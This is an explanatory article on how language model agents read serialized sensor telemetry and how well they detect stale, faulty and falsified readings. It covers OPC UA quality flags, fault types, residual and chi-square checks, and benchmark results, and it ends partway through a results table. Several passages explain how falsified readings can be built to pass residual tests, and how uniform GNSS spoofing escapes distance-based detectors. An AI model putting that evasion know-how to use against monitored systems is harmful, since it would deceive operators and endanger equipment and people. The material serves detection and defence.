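# Language model agents acting on sensor readings: how well they detect stale, faulty and falsified data

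## How a sensor reading reaches a language model, and how it can be wrong

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly reads observations and chooses actions, which software or machines carry out. Some agents control or supervise physical equipment such as heaters, pumps, robots and laboratory instruments. Such an agent gets information about the state of its equipment only through telemetry, the measurements and status messages that the equipment sends. A program converts the telemetry into text, as a sentence or a short record, and places it in the model's prompt. This conversion is called serialization.

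That text can be wrong if an instrument sticks, a network link fails, a technician enters the wrong scale factor, or an intruder changes a number in transit. An error does more harm here than in a written summary because the agent works in a closed loop, where its actions change the system whose readings it sees next. If an agent starts a pump because of a false reading, the pump may run for as long as the reading stays false.

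### From the instrument to the valve

An example is a water tank 3 m high with a floor area of 3 m². A level sensor measures the water depth, and two flow meters measure the inflow and outflow. At 14:00 the level is 2.00 m, the inflow is 120 litres per minute and the outflow is 90. The surplus of 30 litres per minute raises the level by 1 cm every minute. The level should stay between 0.50 m and 2.50 m. Below 0.50 m, the outlet pump draws air. The agent sets the target inflow, and a conventional controller adjusts the inlet valve to maintain it.

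The level reading starts as a small voltage from a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank. A transmitter converts the voltage to a standard signal, commonly a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If 4 mA stands for an empty tank and 20 mA for a full one, 2.00 m becomes 14.67 mA. An industrial controller, a rugged computer wired to the instruments, samples the current and stores an integer, perhaps 2000 for 2,000 mm, in a numbered memory slot. Other programs fetch the value over a protocol such as Modbus, which transmits little more than the integer, or OPC UA, which can attach a time and a quality flag. Many plants also copy the value to a message bus or a database of past values. In a robot, middleware such as ROS carries messages from the sensor drivers to the rest of the software.

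A program then turns the reading into text for the model. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes one design in which fixed rules translate a change in a raw signal, such as a single flipped bit, into a text description of an event. A prompt template combines such run-time data with the agent's role, its instructions and the required reply format, and software parses the reply into a command. In other designs, the model requests readings as needed. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *IndustriConnect*, built adapters that offer Modbus, OPC UA and a third protocol to an AI assistant as callable tools. Every reply has four fields: success, data, error and meta. The success field shows only whether the protocol action worked, so a call can succeed even when it returns a false value from a stuck gauge.

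For the tank, the finished text might be this:

```json
{"level": 2.00, "inflow": 120, "outflow": 90}
```

The model might answer with an inflow setting of 90, which would stop the rise. A program checks that the number is within permitted limits, then writes it to the conventional controller, which moves the valve.

### How much the model controls

A model that only advises would recommend 90 litres per minute to a person, who decides. In supervisory control, the model sends that number straight to the faster conventional controller. In direct control, the model sets the valve position itself, with no faster controller to correct it.

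Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, argue for the supervisory arrangement and draw their own lines slightly differently: they also count design-time uses, where a model writes control code or rules before the equipment runs. In simplified form, their description of supervisory control is

u(t) = κ(x(t), θ(t_k)), for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1}

Here u is the action on the equipment, x is the measured state, κ is the conventional controller, and θ(t_k) are the settings from the model's most recent successful call. The settings stay fixed between calls, which come seconds or minutes apart, and if a call fails, the old settings remain in use. The model also takes time to answer. If it takes two minutes, the tank is 2 cm fuller than the reading it used. It is therefore normal for every reading to be somewhat old, and whether a reading is too old depends on how fast the measured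 quantity can change.

The conventional controller protects against bad readings less than one might expect from its speed. At this tank it relies on the inflow meter, so a fault in the level sensor misleads only the agent. If it used the level sensor to regulate the level, both the controller and the agent would act on the same wrong reading.

### Kinds of wrong reading

The true level was 1.80 m at 13:40, 1.90 m at 13:50 and 2.00 m at 14:00. Under each kind of error the agent might receive these values instead:

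| Error | 13:40 | 13:50 | 14:00 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 1.80 | 1.90 | 7.40 | An electrical fault gave a value taller than the tank |
| Frozen | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | The sensor stuck at 13:40 |
| Offset | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.70 | The sensor always reads 0.30 m low |
| Drifting | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 | The error grows by 5 cm every ten minutes |
| Missing | 1.80 | 1.90 | null | No value arrived |
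| Stale | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | The link failed after 13:40 and software repeated the last value |
| Falsified | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.60 | An attacker wants the agent to overfill the tank |
| Wrong unit | 5.91 | 6.23 | 6.56 | The values are in feet, the agent expects metres |

*Fault Matters* (2019) models a reading as x′ = α + βx + η, where x is the true value, α an offset, β a gain and η noise. An offset fault adds a constant α. A wrong unit has the same effect as a wrong β, which is 3.28 when a level in feet is read as metres. The result can still look plausible. For example, a nearly empty tank at 0.60 m gives 1.97 in feet, which is well within the limits of 0.50 and 2.50 when read as metres. *Tureis* (2026) defines drift as an error d(k − k₀) that grows steadily from the sample k₀ at which the drift began. A frozen sensor returns the same value for longer than the process could plausibly stay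 constant. A constant reading alone does not show that a sensor is frozen, because a tank with equal inflow and outflow also has a constant level.

An out-of-range value is the easiest error to catch if the model knows the range. The prompts in *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) begin by listing the acceptable limits and unit for each quantity. The short tank record has no such list, so a model that reads 7.40 there would need to know the tank's height from elsewhere to recognize an impossible value.

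Classifications of sensor faults differ on borderline cases. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults into errors of value, timing and availability, and puts a stuck sensor under availability with missing data, because in both cases new information has stopped arriving. The two still differ greatly for an agent, because a null is visible in the text, while a repeated 1.80 looks like a measurement. Falsified readings, such as false distances from a robot's range sensor, don't belong to any one group, because an attacker can imitate any fault or, more usefully for the attacker, normal operation.

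Wrong values that stay within limits and keep changing are harder to detect. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, describe biased, delayed and stale measurements that look plausible and set off no alarm. A level transmitter gave such a reading before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), liquid in a tower had reached 30 m, fifteen times the normal level, while the transmitter indicated 2.64 m and falling. Neither a range check nor a check for frozen values would have flagged that reading.

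### What the text leaves out

The frozen and stale rows of the table are identical. In the frozen case the measurement is new and wrong, and asking again will return the same number. In the stale case the measurement was right at 13:40, and a restored link will cure it. An agent that sees only the short record cannot choose between these responses. It would need something like this, which shows the stale case:

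```json
{
  "sent_at": "14:00:00",
  "level": {"value": 1.80, "unit": "m",
            "quality": "Uncertain", "measured_at": "13:40:00"},
  "inflow": {"value": 120, "unit": "L/min",
             "quality": "Good", "measured_at": "14:00:00"},
  "outflow": {"value": 90, "unit": "L/min",
              "quality": "Good", "measured_at": "14:00:00"},
  "sample_every_s": 600,
  "level_history": {"13:20": 1.60, "13:30": 1.70, "13:40": 1.80}
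}
```

The same moment without those fields:

```json
{"level": 1.80, "inflow": 120, "outflow": 90}
```

If the sensor had frozen, the full record would have a measurement time of 14:00 and quality Good, but its history would contain 1.80 three times over twenty minutes in which the flow meters recorded 600 litres entering the tank. The sampling interval matters because three equal values point to a fault if they were taken ten minutes apart during that inflow, but not if they were taken a second apart.

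Real timestamps are harder to interpret than the example suggests. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* describes two that OPC UA can send with each value. The source timestamp should mark the last change in the value or its status. The server timestamp marks when the server received the value or last determined that it was accurate. Suppose a device checks its sensor every half second and last sent a new value three minutes ago. If the connection is working, that value is still current even though its source timestamp is three minutes old, and the server timestamp advances every half second. A stuck sensor would produce the same two timestamps, because its value would not change either.

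The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* defines a code for when a connection is lost and the last good value may no longer be current. The server timestamp then shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time when the value was last verified is no longer available. An agent that receives the value and the server timestamp, but not the code, could see a recent time next to an old value. For stale data in general, the foundation leaves detection to the receiving program, which must check the timestamps.

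The code is a quality flag, sent with a value to show whether the instrument or network has rated it good, uncertain or bad. Other codes cover sensor failure, faulty calibration, values outside the defined range and values that someone has overwritten by hand. The OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires client programs to check the status before using any result and never to use a result marked bad. It also defines a bit that signals a change in a value's meaning, such as a change of engineering units. These flags cover only problems the equipment has detected, so if a gauge sticks and no software detects it, its readings are still marked Good.

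Connectors for language models do not always pass the marks on. Glama, a directory of tools for AI assistants, carries the code of an OPC UA connector whose read function returns one line of text with the data point's identifier and value, but no timestamp, status or unit.

The loss of a status flag is hard to see afterwards, because several systems treat a missing status as Good. Under the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue*, the JSON form of a reading leaves out the status field when the status is Good. Cirrus Link's *Basic Message Components* states that its modules for Sparkplug, a convention for industrial messages, often omit good quality marks, and that receivers should take a missing mark as Good. Cognite's *Status codes*, which documents an industrial time-series database, also treats a missing status as Good. So a program that strips an Uncertain flag from the tank's record makes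 the reading look Good under these conventions. By default, Cognite's database also omits bad points from its responses. A program that asks for recent values during a sensor failure may therefore get only the older good ones, and if it forwards the newest of those, it replaces a flagged fault with an unflagged stale reading.

In systems that send a value only when it changes, silence can mean either that the value is unchanged or that the connection has dropped. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts Sparkplug, says this practice cuts network traffic by 80 to 95%, but only if receivers always know whether a device is connected. When a device loses its connection, applications can mark its data as stale. If the program that writes the prompt ignores that mark, an unchanged value and a lost connection look the same in the prompt.

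One reason programmers leave data out is that telemetry can take up many tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. *ONTO* (2026) reports a query over 1,000 telemetry records in JSON that used more than 700,000 tokens, of which the sensor values accounted for only a fraction. Including past readings can use even more. *Flash-Fusion* (2025) puts one day of readings from a heart monitor sampling 200 times a second at about 86 million tokens, or 86 times what a model with a one-million-token limit can take in at once. Programmers therefore have to leave some data out, but a timestamp and a quality flag on the latest value add few tokens. Some pipelines add information, such as the software in *Making the Telemetry Pipeline Measurable* (2026), which attaches further timestamps to each message as it processes it.

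*Buncefield*, the official investigation report, describes how a frozen level reading caused a disaster at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. At 03:05 on 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank went on filling. The gauging system's three high-level alarms all depended on the stuck reading, which stayed below their thresholds, and a separate high-level switch also failed. Petrol was spilling from the roof by 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data, a comparison that the tank's two flow meters make possible.

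### Sensor faults and process faults

When instruments disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is right. In the earlier tank example, the correct level at 14:00 is 2.00 m. Ten minutes later the flow meters still show 120 in and 90 out, so the level should be 2.10 m, but the level sensor reads 1.90 m. Engineers call this 0.20 m gap a residual, and it has at least two possible explanations.

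In one story, the tank is leaking 60 litres per minute. This is a process fault, meaning that the equipment has failed and the sensors are reporting the effects correctly. The agent should believe the level reading, call for help and raise the inflow to 150 to keep the tank from emptying. In the other story, the level sensor has begun to drift downward by 2 cm a minute, but the water is actually at 2.10 m. This is a sensor fault, which Windmann and colleagues describe as corrupting the data "without changing the underlying physical process". The agent should disregard the level reading and lower the inflow to 90.

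Either remedy does damage if the agent has misdiagnosed the problem. If it raises the inflow to 150 but the sensor was at fault, the true level rises by 2 cm a minute and water runs over the rim at 14:55. The sensor's downward drift of 2 cm a minute cancels the rise, so the reading stays at 1.90, just as it would if the agent had correctly compensated for a leak. If the agent lowers the inflow to 90 but the leak was real, the level falls by 2 cm a minute and the outlet pump draws air at 15:20.

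Evidence that is independent of the suspect sensor can distinguish between the two explanations. It could come from a second level gauge, a float switch, or a person who looks for water on the floor. Zong and colleagues point out that two variables may agree only because they share an instrument or because software calculates one from the other. For example, a tank volume calculated as three times the level would show 5.70 m³ at 14:10 and match the 1.90 m reading whether or not the tank was leaking.

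## What any controller can and cannot tell from its readings

A controller can judge a reading only by comparing it with other readings, including earlier ones, and with what it knows about the equipment. If two situations produce the same readings, and the controller's other knowledge is the same in both, it has no grounds for acting differently. This limit applies to human operators, conventional programs and language models. But many errors leave traces in the readings, and engineers have several standard ways of finding them.

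### Limits and voting

The simplest check is a range limit, which rejects impossible values. A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast to be real. The examples from here on use a smaller tank than before, with a floor area of 1 m², so 10 litres of water add 1 cm of depth. If its inlet can deliver at most 100 litres per minute, the level cannot rise by more than 10 cm in a minute, so a jump from 1.20 m to 1.60 m in that time must be an error. A wrong but plausible value passes both checks, and so does a frozen one, since it never changes.

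A second sensor can expose such errors. If two gauges measuring the same level read 1.20 m and 1.70 m, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. If a third gauge reads 1.21 m, a program can take the middle value, 1.21 m, and ignore the outlier. This voting depends on the sensors failing independently. If a technician gave two of the three gauges the same wrong scale factor, the program would take a wrong value and ignore the correct one.

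The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of automation acting on false data from one sensor. Its flight-control function MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board.

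The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, says that the aircraft's original left sensor had produced fault messages, including one that its signal was out of range. An engineer replaced it the day before the crash. The replacement had a constant error of 21 degrees, which the installation test should have revealed, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had carried out the test successfully. The aircraft could detect the old sensor's fault but not the new one's. The FAA explains that the onboard computer detects a broken circuit and stops marking the sensor's data as valid. A bent vane or a wrong calibration leaves the circuit intact, so the computer sends a wrong angle marked as valid, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

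The flight recorder stored a difference of about 21 degrees between the two sensors from the takeoff run onwards, but the cockpit did not display it. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, MCAS reset and issued another command five seconds later. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, apparently to get a second source. According to KNKT, asking could not help, partly because air traffic control's altitude figure came from the aircraft's own transmitter. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and, without knowing which sensor was wrong, switched off the electric stabilizer trim and landed safely at their destination.

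A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators attributed the loss of control to an erroneous angle-of-attack input from a single source. How far MCAS could move the stabilizer also mattered. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had raised this limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, so the stabilizer could move much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

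If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the revised software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides. While the sensors agree within that limit, the software uses the median of the two current angles and its own previous result, which dampens small oscillations in one sensor. If the computer has already detected that one sensor has failed, MCAS relies on the other without this comparison. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure in the same flight extremely improbable, and because the new software limits the result to a single nose-down command.

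### Checking sensors against physical laws

A physical law can sometimes take the place of a second sensor, which engineers call analytical redundancy. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divided the work into two stages. A program first calculates residuals, then checks whether they are large enough to indicate a failure. Ray, Geiger and colleagues combined direct and calculated measurements in an operating nuclear reactor, and detected and located failures in both sensors and plant components. Aircraft commonly use duplicate hardware. Analytical redundancy suits unmanned aircraft that have no room for duplicates, but Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, note that its safety is harder to certify.

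For the tank, the relevant law is that water does not appear or vanish. Over a period Δt, the residual is

r = Δh − (q_in − q_out) × Δt / A

Here Δh is the change in the level reading, q_in and q_out are the inflow and outflow readings, and A is the floor area. With an inflow of 50 and an outflow of 20 litres per minute, 300 litres should collect in ten minutes and raise the level by 30 cm. Suppose the level reading stays at 1.20 m. The residual is then −30 cm, far more than normal measurement error, so something is wrong. The equation gives no indication of what it is, because at least four faults produce exactly these readings:

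| Fault | True inflow | True outflow | True change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor stuck | 50 | 20 | +30 cm |
| Inflow meter reads 30 too high | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Outflow meter reads 30 too low | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Leak of 30 litres per minute | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Even a more capable controller cannot tell from these three readings which of the four faults has occurred. It can only rank them by how often each occurs. More instruments would narrow the choice. If a second level gauge shows a rise of 30 cm, the first is almost certainly stuck. If the second gauge also shows no rise, the cause is probably a faulty flow meter or a leak. A second inflow meter could then check the first, but only a second outflow meter or a look at the floor could distinguish a leak from a faulty outflow meter.

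The equation can fail to reveal a delay. If all three readings arrive ten minutes late, they agree with one another perfectly while the true level is 30 cm higher than the reading. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated power grid. It tested a detector for errors in the messages that AI agents send one another, such as forecasts and voltage estimates, while the grid's sensors worked normally. The detector compares the messages with measurements and a simplified physical model of the grid. It did worst on old messages sent again as if they were new, scoring 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because an old message can be physically consistent. A rival method that recomputed the agents' answers with separately trained models and repeated samples scored above 0.93 on every type of error.

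### Slow drift

Every check needs some tolerance, and a slow error can stay within it. Suppose a program checks every ten minutes whether the change in the tank's level matches its flows, raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 3 cm, and then starts again from the current level reading. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 cm per minute adds 1 cm of error between checks, so after five hours the reading can be 30 cm wrong without triggering an alarm.

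If the program never restarted its calculation, the residual would reach 3 cm after half an hour. But small errors in the flow meters would also add up. At an inflow of 50 litres per minute, a meter that reads 1% too high would add 0.05 cm to the residual every minute and trigger a false alarm after an hour.

In a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, the program takes the size of the residual for each ten-minute period, subtracts an allowance, here 0.5 cm, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The 1% meter error produces residuals of 0.5 cm, so it adds nothing. The drift adds 0.5 cm each period, bringing the total to 3 cm after an hour. A drift half as fast would also add nothing, yet it could make the reading wrong by 72 cm in a day. A smaller allowance would catch this slower drift but cause more false alarms from the flow meters.

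Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, derived a minimum detectable rate for a related problem. In their simulations, an attacker sends false satellite-positioning signals that slowly shift the apparent position of a group of drones. A detector compares these positions with an independent reference, such as a camera system, which itself drifts at up to γ centimetres per second. Over a flight of length T, the alarm threshold has to be at least γT, or the reference's own drift would set it off. If the attacker shifts the positions in the same direction as the drift, the drift hides another γT. An attack that begins at time t_s therefore triggers the alarm only if its speed exceeds

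v* = 2γ / (1 − t_s/T)

For an attack that begins a quarter of the way through the flight, the slowest false shift the detector can catch is 2.67γ, where γ is the rate at which the reference drifts. The simulations gave 2.66γ plus about 1.3 cm per second for measurement noise. With a reference that drifts by 1 cm per second, the detector would miss false shifts slower than about 4 cm per second. Cumulative tests did better when the drift completely hid the attack from a test of single residuals, because they detected the change in trend when the attack began. They could not detect an attack that began at the same time as the drift and followed the same path.

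### The chi-square test and falsified readings

Large systems have many sensors and many physical relations between them, so engineers often combine all the residuals into one number. Power grids are the standard example. Operators estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltages at its junctions, from meter readings across the network. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the simplified linear model

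z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown state variables and e the measurement errors. The matrix H, which follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, determines what each meter should read for any given state. A program finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more precise meters, and calculates the residual z − Hx̂. If its length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the program reports that some readings are bad.

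If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and each residual is divided by its meter's typical error, the sum of the squared residuals follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator picks an acceptable rate of false alarms, often 5%, and sets the threshold at the value that the sum exceeds that often when the readings are good.

For example, three gauges on one tank give m = 3 and n = 1. Each gauge has a typical error of 1 cm, and the 5% threshold for the sum of squares is 5.99. Readings of 200, 201 and 199 cm give an estimate of 200 cm and a sum of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which passes. If the second gauge reads 206 cm instead, the estimate rises to 201.7 cm, the sum rises to 28.7 and the program raises an alarm.

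Real measurement errors may not fit the assumptions used to set an alarm threshold. In the simulated grid of Bahi and Masrur, a chi-square threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms produced 0.9%, which suggests that it was less sensitive than intended. A threshold set by ranking scores from known good data produced 5.07%, but the rate rose to 16.7% for correct values that appeared at the same moment as a false one. A false value enlarges the residuals of physically related correct values, so an alarm indicates that something is wrong more reliably than it identifies the wrong value.

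Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can falsify readings without changing the residual at all. The attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, so that the program receives z_a = z + a. If the attacker chooses a = Hc for any list of numbers c, the false amounts are exactly what the meters would have shown had the state really changed by c. The best-fitting estimate then moves by c as well, from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

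‖z_a − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z + a − Hx̂ − Hc‖ = ‖z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The last step holds because a − Hc is zero. If the original readings passed the test, the falsified ones pass too, however large c is. If an attacker adds 50 cm to every reading on the tank with three gauges, the readings become 250, 251 and 249 cm. The estimate becomes 250 cm, but the sum of squares is still 2. On the tank with flow meters, an attacker can hide the 30 cm rise by holding the level reading flat and changing the outflow reading from 20 to 50.

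The attack also bypasses earlier methods for finding several bad readings that reinforce one another because, as Liu and colleagues point out, all of those methods begin by checking whether the residual is too large. But the attacker has to know H and alter the right meters. In simulations of a grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, changing one state variable by a chosen amount usually required altering 10 meters.

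Protecting some of the meters from tampering can prevent such an attack. The attacker has to change every meter whose entry in Hc is not zero, so a protected meter rules out many choices of c. If the protected meters determine the whole state by themselves, no undetectable attack remains. For the three gauges, protecting one is enough, because adding 50 cm to the other two would make them clearly disagree with it.

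The drone attack works the same way. If the false signals shift every drone by the same amount, the distances between them don't change, so a detector that compares only those distances can't detect the shift. Park and Yoo tested one such detector, which flagged the attack 1.7% of the time, less often than its allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. Giving some of the drones an independent position reference made the shift detectable, but a 10% rate of the references failing together cut detection from 100% to 17%.

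### How much to distrust an alarm

No check is perfect, so a controller needs an estimate of how likely a reading is to be wrong and a rule for acting on that estimate. Its distrust is calibrated when the estimate matches how often such readings are wrong, and the rule accounts for both the harm of trusting a wrong reading and the harm of rejecting a correct one.

The first part is a matter of Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with how common faults are. Suppose 1% of readings are faulty, and a check raises an alarm for 95% of the faulty readings and 2% of the good ones. Of 10,000 readings, 100 are faulty and 95 of those cause an alarm. The 9,900 good readings cause 198 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a fault is therefore

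P(fault | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 95 / 293 ≈ 32%

Two alarms in three are false, even though the check is right about 98% of the time. If there is no alarm, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.05%. The result depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Share of readings that are faulty | Chance of a fault after one alarm | After alarms from two independent checks |
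|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 32% | 96% |
| 10% | 84% | 99.6% |

The last column assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Two checks that use the same flow meter would often be wrong together, so the second alarm would add much less evidence. The share of faulty readings has to come from another source, such as maintenance records. Anyone who knew the history of the Buncefield gauge should have started from a higher share than for a reliable gauge.

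Bayes' rule also explains why a controller cannot detect a well-made falsification by reasoning alone. The probability that a reading is false changes according to how much more likely the evidence is if the reading is false than if it is true. In the example above, an alarm is 47.5 times as likely for a faulty reading as for a good one. If falsified readings look exactly like an ordinary day's readings, this ratio is 1 and the probability does not change.

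The second part of calibrated distrust is the decision. Let p be the probability that the reading is wrong, C_d the cost of distrusting a correct reading and C_t the cost of trusting a wrong one. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Distrust then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_d, and trust has an expected cost of p × C_t. Distrust is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_d < p × C_t, or p > C_d / (C_d + C_t)

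The threshold for acting is thus the cost of wrongly distrusting the reading, divided by the sum of the costs of wrongly distrusting and wrongly trusting it. Suppose the tank holds a flammable solvent, and a spill would cost nine times as much as a needless shutdown. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. After a single alarm, the probability that the reading is wrong is 32%, so an agent should stop the inflow even though the alarm is probably false. If the tank holds water for a process that a shutdown would ruin, a needless shutdown might cost four times as much as an overflow. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. The agent should keep the process running after one alarm and stop it only if a second, independent check also raises an alarm, which brings the probability that the reading is wrong to 96%.

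Often the controller can also find out more before choosing whether to stop. After one alarm at the solvent tank, the best immediate choice is to stop, though there is a 68% chance that the stop is needless. A check that establishes whether a stop is needed, before the tank can overflow, is therefore worth up to 68% of the cost of a needless shutdown. At the water tank, the same check is worth up to 32% of the cost of an overflow. Sending someone to look at the tank will often cost less than either amount.

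## Tests on recorded sensor data

Much of the evidence on how well language models notice bad readings comes from tests that use no physical equipment. A researcher puts recorded or simulated readings in a prompt, asks the model what is wrong and compares its answer with a known label. One study can cover thousands of cases because the answers don't control anything.

Most of these tests report precision, recall and F1. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of real anomalies that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

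F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is easy to misread because it does not count normal cases correctly left unflagged. If half the cases are anomalous, a program that always raises an alarm has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. If three quarters are anomalous, its F1 rises to 86%.

### Early tests

*Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B on 11 datasets. The researchers' software, SigLLM, subtracts the smallest value in a series from all the others, rounds the results and drops the decimal point. The last two steps turn 0.2437, 0.3087, 0.002 and 0.462 into "244,309,2,462". SigLLM can also put spaces between the digits, because OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, cuts long numbers into chunks. The spaces improved GPT-3.5's results but worsened those of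 Mistral, whose tokenizer already separates digits.

This conversion also removes constant offsets. If a sensor always reads a tank's level 0.30 m too low, the program subtracts the minimum and produces the same text as it would for correct readings, so no model could detect the error.

SigLLM tested two ways of using language models to detect anomalies. In the first, the model listed the anomalies in a series directly. In the second, it only predicted the next values, and ordinary code flagged readings that were far from the predictions. Prediction scored higher on all 11 datasets, with an F1 135% higher, because the direct method produced many false alarms. The language models reached an average F1 of 0.525, better than a simple moving average, but the best specialised deep-learning detectors scored about 30% higher.

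Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, gave models the same time series as text and as graphs. Some anomalies were values far outside the normal range, which a model can spot even if it ignores the order of the readings. Others were changes of trend or rhythm, or single values that were normal on their own but did not fit the readings around them. The models did significantly better with graphs than with text. Asking them to reason step by step did not help and often made the results worse. Zhou and Yu concluded that the models could understand trivial anomalies, but found no evidence that they could understand subtle real-world ones.

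The later studies in this section all used text, so they do not show whether graphs still have an advantage. They test other ways of preparing the numbers, and some use much newer models.

### Simulated heating and cooling faults

In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi simulated ten days of operation of a building's heating and cooling system. Nine sensors each gave one reading an hour. The researchers injected refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters, some overlapping. For each hour, GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-4o received a window of recent data and had to decide whether the latest hour was anomalous.

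The data came as a table of raw numbers, as summary statistics such as the mean, the range and the trend, or as both. Some prompts added examples of normal operation, which made no consistent difference. For comparison, a fixed rule flagged any window that went outside the normal range, varied more than usual or shifted suddenly. The results for GPT-4.1-nano were:

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
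|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Statistics and raw numbers | 0.72–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Raw numbers | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Fixed rule, no model | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models work best with summary statistics, but the model given those statistics may have scored well because it flagged nearly every hour as anomalous. The fixed rule found every anomaly, and its precision equals its accuracy. An imperfect detector that misses nothing can have equal precision and accuracy only if it flags every case. So, to within rounding, the rule flagged every hour, and about 73% of the hours were anomalous. The model with summary statistics came very close to doing the same. The setup with raw numbers and raw examples of normal data tied for the lowest F1 in this test,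 0.79, but it was the only one with a precision above 0.73, so it may have been slightly better at telling normal hours from anomalous ones.

Window length had little effect. When given summary statistics, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.82 with 24 hours of data and 0.84 with 36 or 48 hours. GPT-4.1-nano did best with 36 hours.

The study also compared one model that looked for all three faults with three copies that looked for one fault each. With GPT-4o, using three copies raised recall from at most 0.76 to about 0.95, but it also produced more false alarms, which lowered accuracy from about 0.68 to 0.55. F1 was almost unchanged, at 0.59 compared with 0.56–0.58 for the single model. GPT-4.1-nano gained more in F1, from at most 0.36 to about 0.44. The fixed rules for naming faults were so strict that they identified none.

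In a separate 20-day simulation with recurring filter blockages, Lee and colleagues showed the models their earlier answers along with the correct ones. Despite this feedback, most setups kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period, with accuracy near zero. GPT-4o given raw numbers gradually stopped reporting faults and reached 100% accuracy, but then missed the next real fault.

All the injected faults were process faults, so the sensor readings were always correct. Even so, GPT-4.1-nano sometimes suggested a sensor fault. When airflow jumped to 1,000 during normal operation, the model attributed the jump to "a sensor malfunction or an operational fault". The simulator can also produce sensor drift, but Lee and colleagues left distinguishing drift from real faults to future work.

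### Anomalies in smart homes

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that includes some faulty sensors. It contains 4,400 samples of smart-home data, half of them normal. Some samples are snapshots, which list the states and readings of 62 devices at one moment. An anomalous snapshot might show an air conditioner set to cooling while the heater in the same room is on. Others are sequences of between 20 and 4,732 timestamped events. An anomalous sequence might show a kitchen tap that stays on for hours after the resident has left. The normal samples came from public recordings and from GPT-5, and the researchers made small edits to normal samples to create the anomalous ones.

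They tested 13 models, the newest from late 2025. The table gives the share of anomalies that five of them found, and the share of normal samples that they wrongly flagged:

| Model | Snapshots: found | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: found | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
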